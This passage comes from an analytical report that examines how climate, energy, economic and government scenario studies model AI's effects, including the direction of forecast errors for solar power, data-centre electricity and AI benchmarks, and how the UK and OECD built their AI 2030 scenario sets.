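A more promising explanation is that the useful work needs only a small share of the computing. Perhaps designing better solar cells and managing grids takes a tenth of AI's electricity in the race, and the rest goes to uses such as video generation and office assistants. A government could then tax or limit those other uses and keep most of the climate benefit. For this to work, the cost-cutting applications must use no more than 12% of AI's electricity in the race (995 ÷ 8,311), which can be checked, and the AI industry must keep improving its models with far fewer paying customers.

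The transport inputs also need explaining, because cheaper travel normally leads to more of it. In the climate-aligned storyline, passenger travel costs half as much but people travel 16% less. In the climate-misaligned one, the cost falls by only 7% but people travel 81% more. Road charges, better public transport or remote work could produce the first combination, and very convenient self-driving cars could produce the second. Still, the researchers seem to have chosen the values mainly by whether they are good or bad for the climate, rather than by whether one would cause another.

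### Effects outside the data centre

Wilson and colleagues model how people use digital technology in much more detail. They run four variations of SSP2 to 2050 in MESSAGEix, a model of the global energy system. Digital technology helps climate goals in two of the variations and undermines those goals in the other two, and each pair has a cautious and an extreme version. They run each variation once with current climate policies and once with policies aimed at limiting warming to 2°C.

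In one adjustment, household energy use for cooling in Pacific Asia in 2050 can be 24% lower or 12% higher than in SSP2. The largest difference in emissions comes from transport, especially private cars. In the worst variation, cheap ride-hailing draws passengers away from buses and trains, while in the best one people share electric vehicles. In 2050, the world generates about twice as much electricity in the worst variation as in the best.

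According to *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, the 2026 paper that reports these runs, the risks from applications in transport and buildings are five times as large as those from data centres and networks. Uncertainty about digital technology is as large as the uncertainty from all the demographic, economic and technological differences between existing climate pathways. Climate policy remains the strongest influence on emissions, but climate-aligned digital technology halves the investment the energy system needs, to $35 trillion, and brings global net zero forward to as early as 2047.

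The supplement gives the 2050 energy demand of data centres and networks in Western Europe as 79 to 347 exajoules (EJ), but the correct unit is almost certainly terawatt-hours (TWh), which would make the reference case 197 TWh. A demand of 347 EJ would be about 96,000 TWh, three times the electricity the whole world used in 2024. The data centre projections come from Fan and colleagues, whose total for the world in 2050 is 1,800 to 5,000 TWh, or 6.5 to 18 EJ.

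The study also challenges the assumption by Ye and colleagues that AI applications can only reduce emissions. Ye and colleagues set the reduction at 3 billion tonnes a year in 2035, midway between two published estimates. LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* summarises one of these, a reduction of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes, which would outweigh the emissions of data centres. Wilson and colleagues consider the available near-term assessments biased towards optimism, and their own variations include applications that increase energy use. If they are right, Ye and colleagues have probably understated how much AI adds to emissions.

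However, every variation in Wilson and colleagues' study keeps SSP2's GDP, so their results don't include the economy-wide effect that adds 12.8 billion tonnes in Ye and colleagues' modest case.

### Shell's AI boom

Shell publishes scenarios for its own planning and for the public. Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) introduced Surge, in which AI sets off a wave of economic growth. A slide by Wood (2025), in *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios*, shows how AI enters the GDP figures:

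GDP = GDP per worker × number of workers

AI makes each worker more productive, which raises the first term, and displaces some workers, which lowers the second. In the 2026 edition, world GDP in Surge reaches $400 trillion by 2060, compared with $315 trillion in Archipelagos, a scenario of trade disputes and national rivalry. Sustainability Magazine's *Shell's Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) reports that data centres in Surge use 5,000 TWh by 2050, about 8% of the world's electricity.

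Surge's economy is 27% larger than Archipelagos' in 2060, so it must emit 21% less carbon dioxide per dollar to match Archipelagos' total emissions, and its emissions per dollar are much lower than that. Shell (2026) has Surge reaching net zero in 2080 and warming of 2°C in 2100, compared with 2.5°C in Archipelagos. In the storyline, richer people want a cleaner environment and governments respond, while technology companies mass-produce energy equipment and pay to take carbon dioxide out of the air. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) adds that AI could make such removal cheaper.

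This is causally consistent, but the half-degree difference isn't an estimate of AI's effect, because Surge and Archipelagos also differ in trade, security and climate policy, and Shell has published no version of Surge without AI. The other assumptions matter too. Slower growth, a stronger focus on energy security and less support for new clean technologies raised warming in 2100 from 2.2°C to 2.5°C between editions of Archipelagos. Shell also has a commercial interest in a scenario in which oil and gas demand rises for years and warming still stops at 2°C, so an outside test of the carbon removal assumptions would be valuable.

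In *AI and the Net-Zero Journey*, Shell researchers (Devarakota, Tsesmetzis and colleagues, 2025) match the company's scenarios with the IEA's data centre cases and with AI electricity scenarios by Paccou and Wijnhoven. They pair Surge with the highest case in each set, in which data centres use over 1,700 TWh in 2035 and emit about 300 million tonnes. That is at most 176 grams per kilowatt-hour, about half of what Fan and colleagues assume for the grid.

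The gap comes mostly from how emissions were calculated. Shell's scenarios lacked detailed emissions data for electricity, so Devarakota and colleagues used emissions per unit of primary energy, which is the energy in fuel before it is burned. Power stations lose much of that energy as heat, so a kilowatt-hour of fossil electricity causes more emissions than a kilowatt-hour of fuel. At 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same data centres would emit about 600 million tonnes.

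Matching scenarios by theme can also produce contradictions. Devarakota and colleagues combine the IEA's baseline, in which data centres use about 1,200 TWh in 2035, with an "energy crisis" in which AI's electricity use falls from 670 TWh in 2030 to 190 TWh in 2035. AI accounts for 70% of data-centre use in 2030, which leaves about 290 TWh for other computing. During a power shortage severe enough to shut down most AI, that other use would have to more than triple in five years, to about 1,010 TWh.

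### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Does AI raise GDP? | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Yes | The same model without added AI, weak policy | 0.1°C or 0.8°C warmer in 2100 |
| *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* | GDP is not among the expert inputs | A baseline without AI | CO₂ to 2040 between 1.4% lower and 11% higher |
| Wilson and colleagues | No | SSP2 | Emissions higher or lower, depending on use |
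| Shell (Surge) | Yes | A divided world with slow growth | 0.5°C cooler in 2100 |

Much of the difference in size comes from growth and how long it compounds. An extra 2.3 percentage points of growth a year, the gap between DICE and revolutionary AI in 2100, would make an economy about 40% larger after 15 years and 5.5 times as large after 75. A study that ends in 2040 misses most of that effect even if it includes growth. The large numbers are also the least certain, because they depend on one growth rate holding for decades.

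The difference in sign between Ye and colleagues and Shell is harder to explain. Stronger climate policy in Surge accounts for part of it, but in Ye and colleagues' model AI still adds 0.2°C or 0.7°C under the best carbon price. AI in their model lowers the economy's carbon intensity for free, up to a limit, but doesn't reduce the cost of deliberate emission cuts, which follows DICE. To cancel out the emissions it causes, AI would have to lower the world's carbon intensity by about 28% in the modest case and 90% in the revolutionary one.

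In Surge, AI makes carbon removal and clean energy equipment cheaper, and a richer world buys more of both. Ye and colleagues could test how much this matters by letting AI output lower the cost of cutting emissions in their model, and Shell could run Surge with carbon removal at today's prices. Until someone runs these tests, whether AI is projected to raise or lower long-run warming depends largely on whether the modeller assumes AI makes deliberate emission cuts cheaper.

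## Does leaving out technological change bias forecasts in a predictable direction?

Even a rough correction to a forecast that leaves out AI requires knowing whether the forecast is too high or too low. Simple algebra shows when this can be known, and old forecasts of solar power, data centres' electricity use and AI itself show how well the algebra works in practice.

### What determines the direction of the error

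Suppose an outcome depends on a technology, and each unit of improvement in the technology changes the outcome by an amount b. For changes that aren't too large,

actual outcome − forecast ≈ b × (actual improvement − assumed improvement) + everything else

If a forecaster holds technology at today's level, the size of the error is the actual improvement multiplied by the effect of each unit of improvement on the outcome. The direction of the error depends on whether the technology gets better or worse and whether improvement raises or lowers the outcome. Better batteries make electric cars cheaper, so a forecast that assumes today's batteries will overestimate the price of electric cars. Better self-driving software might lead people to share cars or to travel more, so a forecast that assumes today's software could overestimate or underestimate traffic.

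A forecast can fail because it omits a technology, because it includes the technology but misjudges how much it will improve, or because it gets the technology right but misses something else, such as a recession. These errors can look alike afterwards. This section covers only omission, although most real forecasting failures mix all three.

Many forecasters extend a past trend instead of holding anything constant, and that trend already includes past technological progress. The table illustrates the effect with invented figures for a pension office that forecasts output per worker over 20 years. Output per worker has so far grown by 1.5% a year, of which technology contributed 0.5 percentage points.

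| Method | Technology's actual contribution | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Actual output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze technology | 0.5 points | 1.0% | 1.5% | 10% above forecast |
| Extend the trend | 0.5 points | 1.5% | 1.5% | As forecast |
| Extend the trend | 1.0 points | 1.5% | 2.0% | 10% above forecast |
| Extend the trend | 0.2 points | 1.5% | 1.2% | 6% below forecast |

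The office can extend the trend, ignore technology completely and still be right if progress continues at the old pace. In the last row, technology improves every year, but the forecast is too high because progress has slowed. A trend forecast is therefore too low only if AI adds more than earlier technologies did, so knowing that AI will improve is not enough to call it too low.

### Solar power

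Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters underestimating a technology. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) compared 2,905 projections of solar system costs from nine integrated assessment modelling teams with actual costs between 2010 and 2020. On average the teams projected a fall of 2.6% a year, and none projected as much as 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year.

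At those rates, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 under the average projection and at least $54 under every projection. It actually cost about $20. Way and colleagues estimate that solar costs fell roughly 10% a year over the long run, which would have given $35. Extrapolating that trend would have removed most of the error, and the rest came from costs falling faster than usual. The comparison slightly favors the trend, because the long-run figure includes some of the forecast years. But Way and colleagues also cite a forecast published in 2010, based on the relationship between cost and cumulative production, that came much closer than any of the models.

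Many of the modelling teams' solar projections included learning, which makes solar cheaper as more of it is built. But the teams also limited how fast solar plants could be built and set "floor costs" below which prices could never fall. Without such limits, a model that factors in future cost reductions from building solar will project implausibly fast construction. The limits could only push the projections towards slower growth and higher costs, however, and actual costs soon fell below several of the floors. The error came from setting the floors too high, rather than from leaving out technological change.

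Forecasts of solar installations were also too low. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the IEA predicted growth of 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, while actual growth averaged 38%. Over ten years, growth of 19% a year, which is within the predicted range, multiplies capacity by 5.7, while growth of 38% multiplies it by 25.

Underestimating deployment and overestimating costs reinforce each other. Creutzig reports that the cost of solar modules fell by about 23% with each doubling of capacity. At that rate, ten years of 38% annual growth in capacity, or about 4.6 doublings, cuts the cost to 30% of its starting value, while ten years of 19% growth cuts it only to 52%. A modeller who had the right learning rate but underestimated deployment would still have projected costs far too high, and those costs would then have made further building look unattractive.

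Creutzig gives reasons besides technology for why models underestimated solar power. Governments supported it with measures such as Germany's guaranteed prices, which most models reduced to a single carbon price, and some households were willing to pay extra for it. Modellers also underestimated the costs of competing technologies. When Creutzig's team put actual solar capacity, actual costs and a revised learning rate into the Potsdam Institute's model, solar supplied 30% to 50% of the world's electricity in 2050. An earlier comparison of scenarios that limit warming to 2°C had put its share at about 5% to 17%.

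The IEA made much the same error for years. A chart by Auke Hoekstra in Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* shows that each year the agency raised its starting point to match the new data, then projected that yearly installations would stay at that level. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland note in pv magazine that even the IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario had installations peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040, a level the industry had nearly reached by 2024, when it installed 593 GW.

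Greenpeace and commercial analysts also forecast too little solar, which suggests that the IEA's low forecasts didn't come from favouring fossil fuels. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, Wood Mackenzie expected in 2019 that installations would level off at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024, but the industry installed about 135 GW in 2020.

A forecast of flat annual solar installations may eventually be right. The IEA's 2025 outlook again has installations averaging around 540 GW a year under current policies, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. In its separate five-year forecast, the agency expected installations to slow slightly between 2026 and 2028 because of weaker growth in China and the United States, as pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports.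 If installations do slow, forecasters who have learned to raise every solar forecast would overshoot.

Extending solar's growth trend has already produced an overestimate. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calculates that solar would supply 20% of the world's primary energy in 2027 if it kept growing at its 30-year average of 42.5% a year. The paper offers this only as an illustration. Jäger-Waldau (2026) puts world solar capacity at 2,953 GW at the end of 2025. Even at the high output per panel in the IEA's net-zero scenario, this capacity would generate about 3,900 TWh a year, which is an eighth of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy.

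There is some evidence that modellers still overestimate solar costs. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares new cost forecasts with the scenarios in the IPCC's latest database. For solar, 85% of the scenarios have higher costs than the paper's median forecast, but for wind the scenarios and forecasts agree well. This compares one set of forecasts with another, so it doesn't yet show that the scenarios are wrong.

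### Data centres

The electricity that data centres use depends on two kinds of technological change that work against each other:

electricity use = amount of computing × electricity per unit of computing

*How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) estimates that the number of applications running on the world's servers rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while data centres' electricity use rose by only 6%, to about 205 TWh. Chips and storage drives became more efficient, software let many applications share a server, and companies moved their computing to large sites with better cooling. The table uses a sixfold rise to show how a 2010 forecast would have turned out if it had left out the growth in applications, the efficiency gains, or both.

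| Forecast for 2018 | TWh |
|---|---|
| Computing grows, efficiency frozen | 1,160 |
| Efficiency improves, computing frozen | 34 |
| Both frozen | 193 |
| Actual | 205 |

A forecaster who ignored technology completely would have done best, because the two omissions almost cancelled out. Adding only the growth in computing would have made the forecast much worse. Adding AI to only one part of a model can have the same effect.

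Real forecasters did something similar but less extreme. They scaled up older estimates in line with internet traffic or investment and concluded that electricity use had about doubled since 2010. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), the study behind Masanet and Lei's figures, notes that these analyses also expected use to triple or quadruple over the next decade.

That prediction may still come true. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030. Steady growth between those figures would give about 730 TWh in 2028, three and a half times the 2018 estimate, although the two sources may not count the same equipment. If use grows that much, the extrapolators will have been right about the growth rate by luck, because they started from a level that was too high and expected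 ordinary internet traffic to drive growth that came largely from AI.

American forecasters made the opposite error and projected too little electricity use. In 2016, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that electricity use by American data centres would stay flat through 2020 if trends continued, or fall if efficiency improved further. The laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that actual use from 2018 to 2020 was higher than in any of the 2016 scenarios, and attributed this to the rise of AI, which the scenarios had left out. Use was flat at about 60 TWh from 2014 to 2016, then rose to 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023.

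Even this clear case of omission involved another error. The 2016 team assumed that the power use of the largest servers would grow by a fixed percentage each year, which produced values higher than those of any server built since. This raised the estimates and partly offset the downward bias from leaving out AI, so the gap between the scenarios and the outcome understates the effect of the omission.

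Extending a past trend can also make a forecast either too high or too low. Koomey and Masanet report in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, then hardly grew from 2010 to 2018. A forecast that extended the first trend would have been far too high for 2018, and one that extended the second would have been far too low for 2023.

Forecasts that include AI have done better so far. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the range in the 2024 report, partly because manufacturers had shipped fewer AI chips than reported earlier. It forecasts 464 TWh for 2028, near the middle of the earlier range of 325 to 580 TWh. The IEA's world projection for 2030 has barely changed from the 945 TWh in *Energy demand from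 AI* (2025), and use grew in 2025 about as the agency had expected. But one or two years is a short test, and agreement between a revised forecast and the old one doesn't show that either is accurate.

Efficiency and the amount of work done are also now changing so fast that a small error in either can greatly change a forecast of electricity use. The IEA reports that electricity use per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while total use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. Taken literally, these figures mean that the data centres did 15 times as much of the same kind of work. In practice the work changed, since generating a video uses far more electricity than answering a question. If efficiency had improved eightfold instead of tenfold, a 15-fold increase in the same kind of work would have raised electricity use by 88% instead of 50%.

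Beyond data centres, even the sign of AI's effect on energy use is uncertain. Koomey and Masanet point out that AI could make fossil fuels cheaper to extract, or could help deploy batteries that let grids use more renewable energy. They conclude that nobody can know in advance whether AI will raise or lower society's energy use in the long run. In the formula, AI's improvement is positive, but b could be positive or negative.

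### AI benchmarks

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast AI progress and the risk of human extinction. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Three questions were about scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results.

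| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups knew that AI was improving but underestimated how much, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The error again came from assuming a wrong value for technological change rather than leaving it out.

It could also have been partly bad luck. The same advances in language models raised all three scores, so this is closer to one surprise than three, and events that good forecasters give a 10% or 20% chance should sometimes happen. If the three results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 740, which would be very hard to attribute to chance.

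*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, finds that both groups overestimated improvements in climate technology. So their underestimates of AI progress don't come from a general habit of expecting too little from technology.

### Growth forecasts that hold AI fixed

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth are a purer example of omission, although it's too early to judge their accuracy. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects fourteen of them, published between 2023 and 2025. They predict that AI will add between 0.07 and about 30 percentage points to annual growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) estimates that the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts of this kind will be nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

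Cunningham also lists each forecast's main assumptions, and the lists show that many of the lower forecasts in effect assume no further progress in what AI can do. The lowest is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who multiplies four numbers:

productivity gain = tasks exposed to AI × share worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

0.71% ≈ 20% × 23% × 27% × 57%

The last figure is implied by Acemoglu's result. His forecast spreads the gain over ten years as companies adopt AI, but it uses a list of exposed tasks from 2023 and keeps the saving per task at the level early studies found. An International Monetary Fund forecast for Europe uses almost the same first three numbers. Goldman Sachs assumes that AI can do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and excludes robots.

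Leaving out technological change makes this forecast too low, because raising any of the first three numbers increases the gain. If AI improves enough to double both the exposed tasks and the share worth automating, and to raise the saving to 40%, the gain becomes 4.2%, about six times as large. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so some of this error has already occurred.

Leaving out technological change biases a forecast downward, but the total error could go either way because it also depends on the other assumptions. Acemoglu thinks early studies covered tasks that are unusually easy for AI, and he lowers his estimated productivity gain to 0.53% to allow for harder ones. Companies may also adopt AI more slowly than the forecast assumes.

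Other economists do allow for improvements in AI. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumes that AI's labour cost savings will rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, but still finds that AI adds only 1.5% to GDP by 2035. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek separate AI's one-off effect on productivity from its effect on innovation. If productivity grows by 1.5% a year and AI adds a one-off gain of 18%, output per worker would be about 59% higher after 20 years. If faster innovation adds another percentage point to annual growth, the increase would be 93%, so a forecast that left out the effect on innovation would miss more than a third of it.

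The IMF's economists sensibly forecast only five years ahead, because their method doesn't capture the changes AI might cause over a longer period. A ten- or twenty-year forecast made with the same fixed numbers would leave out more, and readers couldn't tell that from the result.

### Official projections

Official projections usually run much further ahead than five years. Pension systems need estimates for several decades, and these depend heavily on a single assumption about productivity growth.

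*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares typical American baselines from government agencies and private forecasters with a survey of economists, AI experts, forecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute and its partners ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make the economy about 5% larger after ten years.

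This gap doesn't show that government forecasters left AI out, because their 2.0% may include some effect from AI and the respondents may have had other reasons for optimism.

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek take their 1.5% from the Congressional Budget Office and add AI's whole effect to it, so they double-count any AI effect already included in that figure.

Even if AI speeds up growth, a pension projection that leaves AI out could err in either direction. Higher productivity normally raises wages, and therefore pension contributions. But in a scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years, growth reaches 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%. In that scenario, a government that had ignored the possibility would underestimate GDP and greatly overestimate revenue from wage taxes.

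Energy agencies are more explicit about their assumptions. The IEA calculates the effect of AI-driven growth separately and finds that it could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4% compared with a trend without it. Smith and colleagues, whose work the US Department of Energy supported, state that they don't model technological breakthroughs, because quantifying them would require speculation beyond the available data. Readers can therefore see the omission and try a different assumption.

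### How much do the track records prove?

The forecasts in these cases erred in both directions. Solar installations and American data centres' electricity use were higher than expected, while solar costs and global data-centre electricity use were lower. The errors about the technologies themselves were more consistent. Forecasters allowed for too little progress in solar panels, server efficiency and AI's abilities, and too little growth in AI computing.

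Four cases are weak evidence for a general rule. If forecasters were equally likely to expect too much or too little progress, the errors in four independent cases would all be in the same direction one time in eight. These cases aren't fully independent, since two of them involve AI, and the thousands of solar forecasts all concern one technology.

They are also famous because the forecasts failed. Researchers have written much less about the many technologies that disappointed. Way and colleagues report that the inflation-adjusted cost of most technologies has stayed roughly constant. Nuclear power has become more expensive, and carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. A 1980 forecast that held the cost of carbon capture constant would have been more accurate than one that predicted a decline.

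A fairer test includes forecasts chosen without regard to their errors. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer's team reviewed every IEA World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022 and found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, even though solar projections were far too low. For most of that period, solar was too small to affect the total, and people needed about as much energy whatever its source. Leaving out technological change can therefore make a forecast of one technology badly wrong while barely affecting the forecast of the whole system.

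Way and colleagues also describe a test of about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, made up to 20 years ahead. The method extrapolates each technology's past relationship between cost and cumulative production, and calculates a margin of error from how irregular the past data were. The actual errors were about as large as the method predicted. The test still included only technologies with decades of data, which probably excludes many that failed early.

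Experience-curve forecasts require an estimate of future production. For example, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) forecasts solar prices to 2025 assuming that cumulative production keeps growing at 32% a year on a logarithmic scale, although most energy experts expected growth to slow. The choice of curve also affects the forecast. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard way of fitting S-curves, which describe technologies that spread slowly, then quickly, and then level off.

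Still, the test helps forecasters distinguish technologies like solar panels from those like carbon capture in advance. Way and colleagues find that technologies that have improved steadily for decades tend to keep improving at a similar rate. Assuming that such a technology stops improving will probably make a cost forecast too high. For a technology without such a record, or an outcome that the technology could either raise or lower, a forecaster would do better to run the forecast with several rates of progress than to add a correction in one direction.

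## How do governments and institutes build sets of AI scenarios?

Planners who want to try several rates of AI progress can take them from published scenarios. The British government, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) have each produced a set that runs to about 2030. They chose their scenarios in very different ways, and only the British government and CFG describe checking combinations of assumptions for consistency.

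### From 32 combinations to five stories

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) began as preparation for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The office chose five "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that are important and hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each factor give 32 possible combinations.

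For the updated version of *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science began with 32 combinations of outcomes from five uncertainties. It used morphological analysis to remove combinations containing inconsistent pairs of outcomes, which takes 40 judgements for a set of this size (ten pairs of uncertainties, with four pairs of outcomes each). This removed 19 combinations, and experts voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they considered most diverse and informative. The report describes these steps but doesn't list the 19 excluded combinations or the pairs that ruled them out, so outsiders can't dispute a particular exclusion.

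The June 2026 update has six uncertainties and five rewritten scenarios. With two extremes for each uncertainty, there are 64 combinations, and the sixth uncertainty adds 20 pairs of outcomes that the 2023 exercise didn't consider separately. According to the report, the method is the same as before, but its account of the elimination and the vote covers only the 2023 set. For the update, it describes new evidence, revised axes, workshops and peer review, but no new shortlist or vote.

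Four of the five scenarios are revisions of old ones. In one, the office lowered capability from 3 to 1, and in another it lowered safety from 4 to 1. It apparently changed the scores directly, without running the elimination again. The new combinations may well be consistent, but the 2023 check can't show that.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
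|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores run from the lowest to the highest plausible outcome for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. (For Slow Burn's access score, the scenario gives 3 and an annex gives 2.)

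Labour displacement is the new uncertainty. In 2023 a single score for "use" covered both how widely people use AI and how it affects their jobs, but the office separated the two after comments from peer reviewers. A single score would have hidden the difference between the Augmented Growth and Take-Off scenarios, which both score 4 for adoption. In Augmented Growth, companies use AI mainly to produce more, people stay involved in most tasks, and many new jobs appear. In Take-Off, most companies automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and half of the workers they replace don't find new jobs.

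### Two economies with the same AI

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, and the report describes their AI systems in almost the same words. Something other than capability must explain why AI adds very little to growth in Slow Burn but a considerable amount in Open Frontier, where many more people also lose their jobs to it.

According to the report's annex, better AI, better security, more international cooperation and wider access all tend to raise adoption. Compared with Slow Burn, Open Frontier has equally good AI, worse security, less cooperation and wider access. Worse security and less cooperation would tend to lower adoption, while wider access would tend to raise it, so the scenario is consistent only if the effect of access outweighs the other two.

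One possible reason in the story is that businesses in Open Frontier can download open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and adapt them at minimal cost. But AI is cheap in Slow Burn too, because developers compete on price and open models have nearly caught up with closed ones. Companies there hold back because of legal liability, imperfect reliability and considerable public opposition. In Open Frontier, AI needs just as much human help and does more damage, including service outages caused by rogue systems. Yet public opinion there is mixed, less hostile than in Slow Burn, and companies give AI more autonomy.

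This is a weak point in the causal reasoning but not a contradiction, since people do put up with risky products that are cheap and useful. A cross-impact analysis would have exposed the weakness, because the office would have had to score how strongly access and security each affect adoption.

### Does better AI always spread further?

The Government Office for Science says its scenarios generally assume that higher capability leads to higher adoption, because more reliable AI has more uses and people trust it more. It acknowledges that adoption could lag behind capability if access is restricted, or if laws, habits and organisations slow it down, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs.

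No scenario in the 2026 set combines very capable AI with slow adoption. Every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. The 2023 set had one exception, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for adoption, but the update merged it into Take-Off. A ministry can therefore no longer use the set to examine what would happen if it spent heavily on retraining workers and very capable AI then spread slowly.

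The report's own evidence suggests that this future belongs among the scenarios. It cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time. In March 2024 these were tasks that would take a human expert about 4 minutes, and by February 2026 they were tasks that would take 12 hours. Business use of AI has more than doubled since late 2023, but only about a quarter of British firms use it, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees do. If all firms were the same size, at most about 8% of employees would be using AI. Consumers have adopted it much faster, with ChatGPT reaching 800 million weekly users by October 2025, so the assumption may hold for individuals but not for companies.

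### What a budget office could not compute

The scores are ordinal, so they rank levels without measuring the distance between them. A score of 4 for adoption means more adoption than a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as much, and the gap between 1 and 3 may be larger or smaller than the gap between 3 and 5. Adding or averaging the scores would be meaningless.

Scenarios with the same adoption score can also differ in how many businesses use AI. Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4, but about half of businesses have adopted AI in the first and most have in the second. The score also reflects how much autonomy companies give AI, so it can't be read as the share of firms that use AI.

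A few assumptions do have numbers. In Augmented Growth, the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. In Transformation Economy, open-weight models are about 18 months behind the best closed ones, and only half of displaced workers find new jobs. But the report doesn't give the number of displaced workers, so readers can't calculate how many remain out of work.

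The scenarios describe most economic effects in words or by historical comparison. In Slow Burn, AI spreads as fast as electricity did, and in Open Frontier it spreads as fast as the internet did. Unemployment reaches "recession-era levels" in Transformation Economy, which could mean about 12%, the British peak in 1984, or 8.5%, the peak in 2011. The difference is more than a million people in today's workforce. A budget office could not compute 2030 GDP, tax revenue, welfare spending or electricity demand from any of the five scenarios without adding its own numbers, and two offices would probably add different ones. The report says that more economic modelling is under way.

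### The OECD's four trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), the OECD's set, covers much less but gives more numbers. Its scenarios differ only in how fast AI improves, and they leave out adoption, jobs and growth. It scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, where 5 is roughly human level. It also projects the length of the tasks that AI could succeed at half the time in mid-2030. The table shows the projections for software engineering, which start from 137 minutes.

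| Trajectory | Assumed growth in task length | Task length in mid-2030 | Ability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at double the starting level | 4 hours | 2 to 3 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 2 to 4 |
| Progress continues | Doubles every 7 months | 24 days | 3 to 4 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | Over a month | 4 to 5 |

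In the third row, eight doublings fit into the 56 months before mid-2030, and 137 minutes × 2⁸ is about 35,000 minutes. That is 24 days of round-the-clock work, or 73 eight-hour working days, which is nearly three and a half months. The storyline says that AI in this trajectory can do tasks that take a person about a month, so the calculation implies considerably more capable AI than the storyline does.

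The fastest trajectory depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and show the alternatives. AI would reach this trajectory's abilities in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time, in 2034 with 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration. The 10% formula also breaks down in about 2031, when task lengths become infinite. This happens because successive doublings take 7, 6.3, 5.67 months and so on, and even an infinite number of them add up to only 70 months.

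Part of the set is already out of date. The paper uses information up to October 2025 and came out in February 2026. The British report gives a task length of 12 hours for that month, while none of the four projections exceeds about four hours. The "stalled" level for 2030 is therefore well below what AI could do at the start of 2026, although the measure covers one kind of task at 50% reliability and AI may have improved less at other things. A planner who wants to study a plateau needs a scenario that starts from current systems.

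The paper gives no probabilities. It reports that the experts its team consulted expected something like the two middle trajectories, though they thought a wide range was possible.

### 512 combinations and four rules

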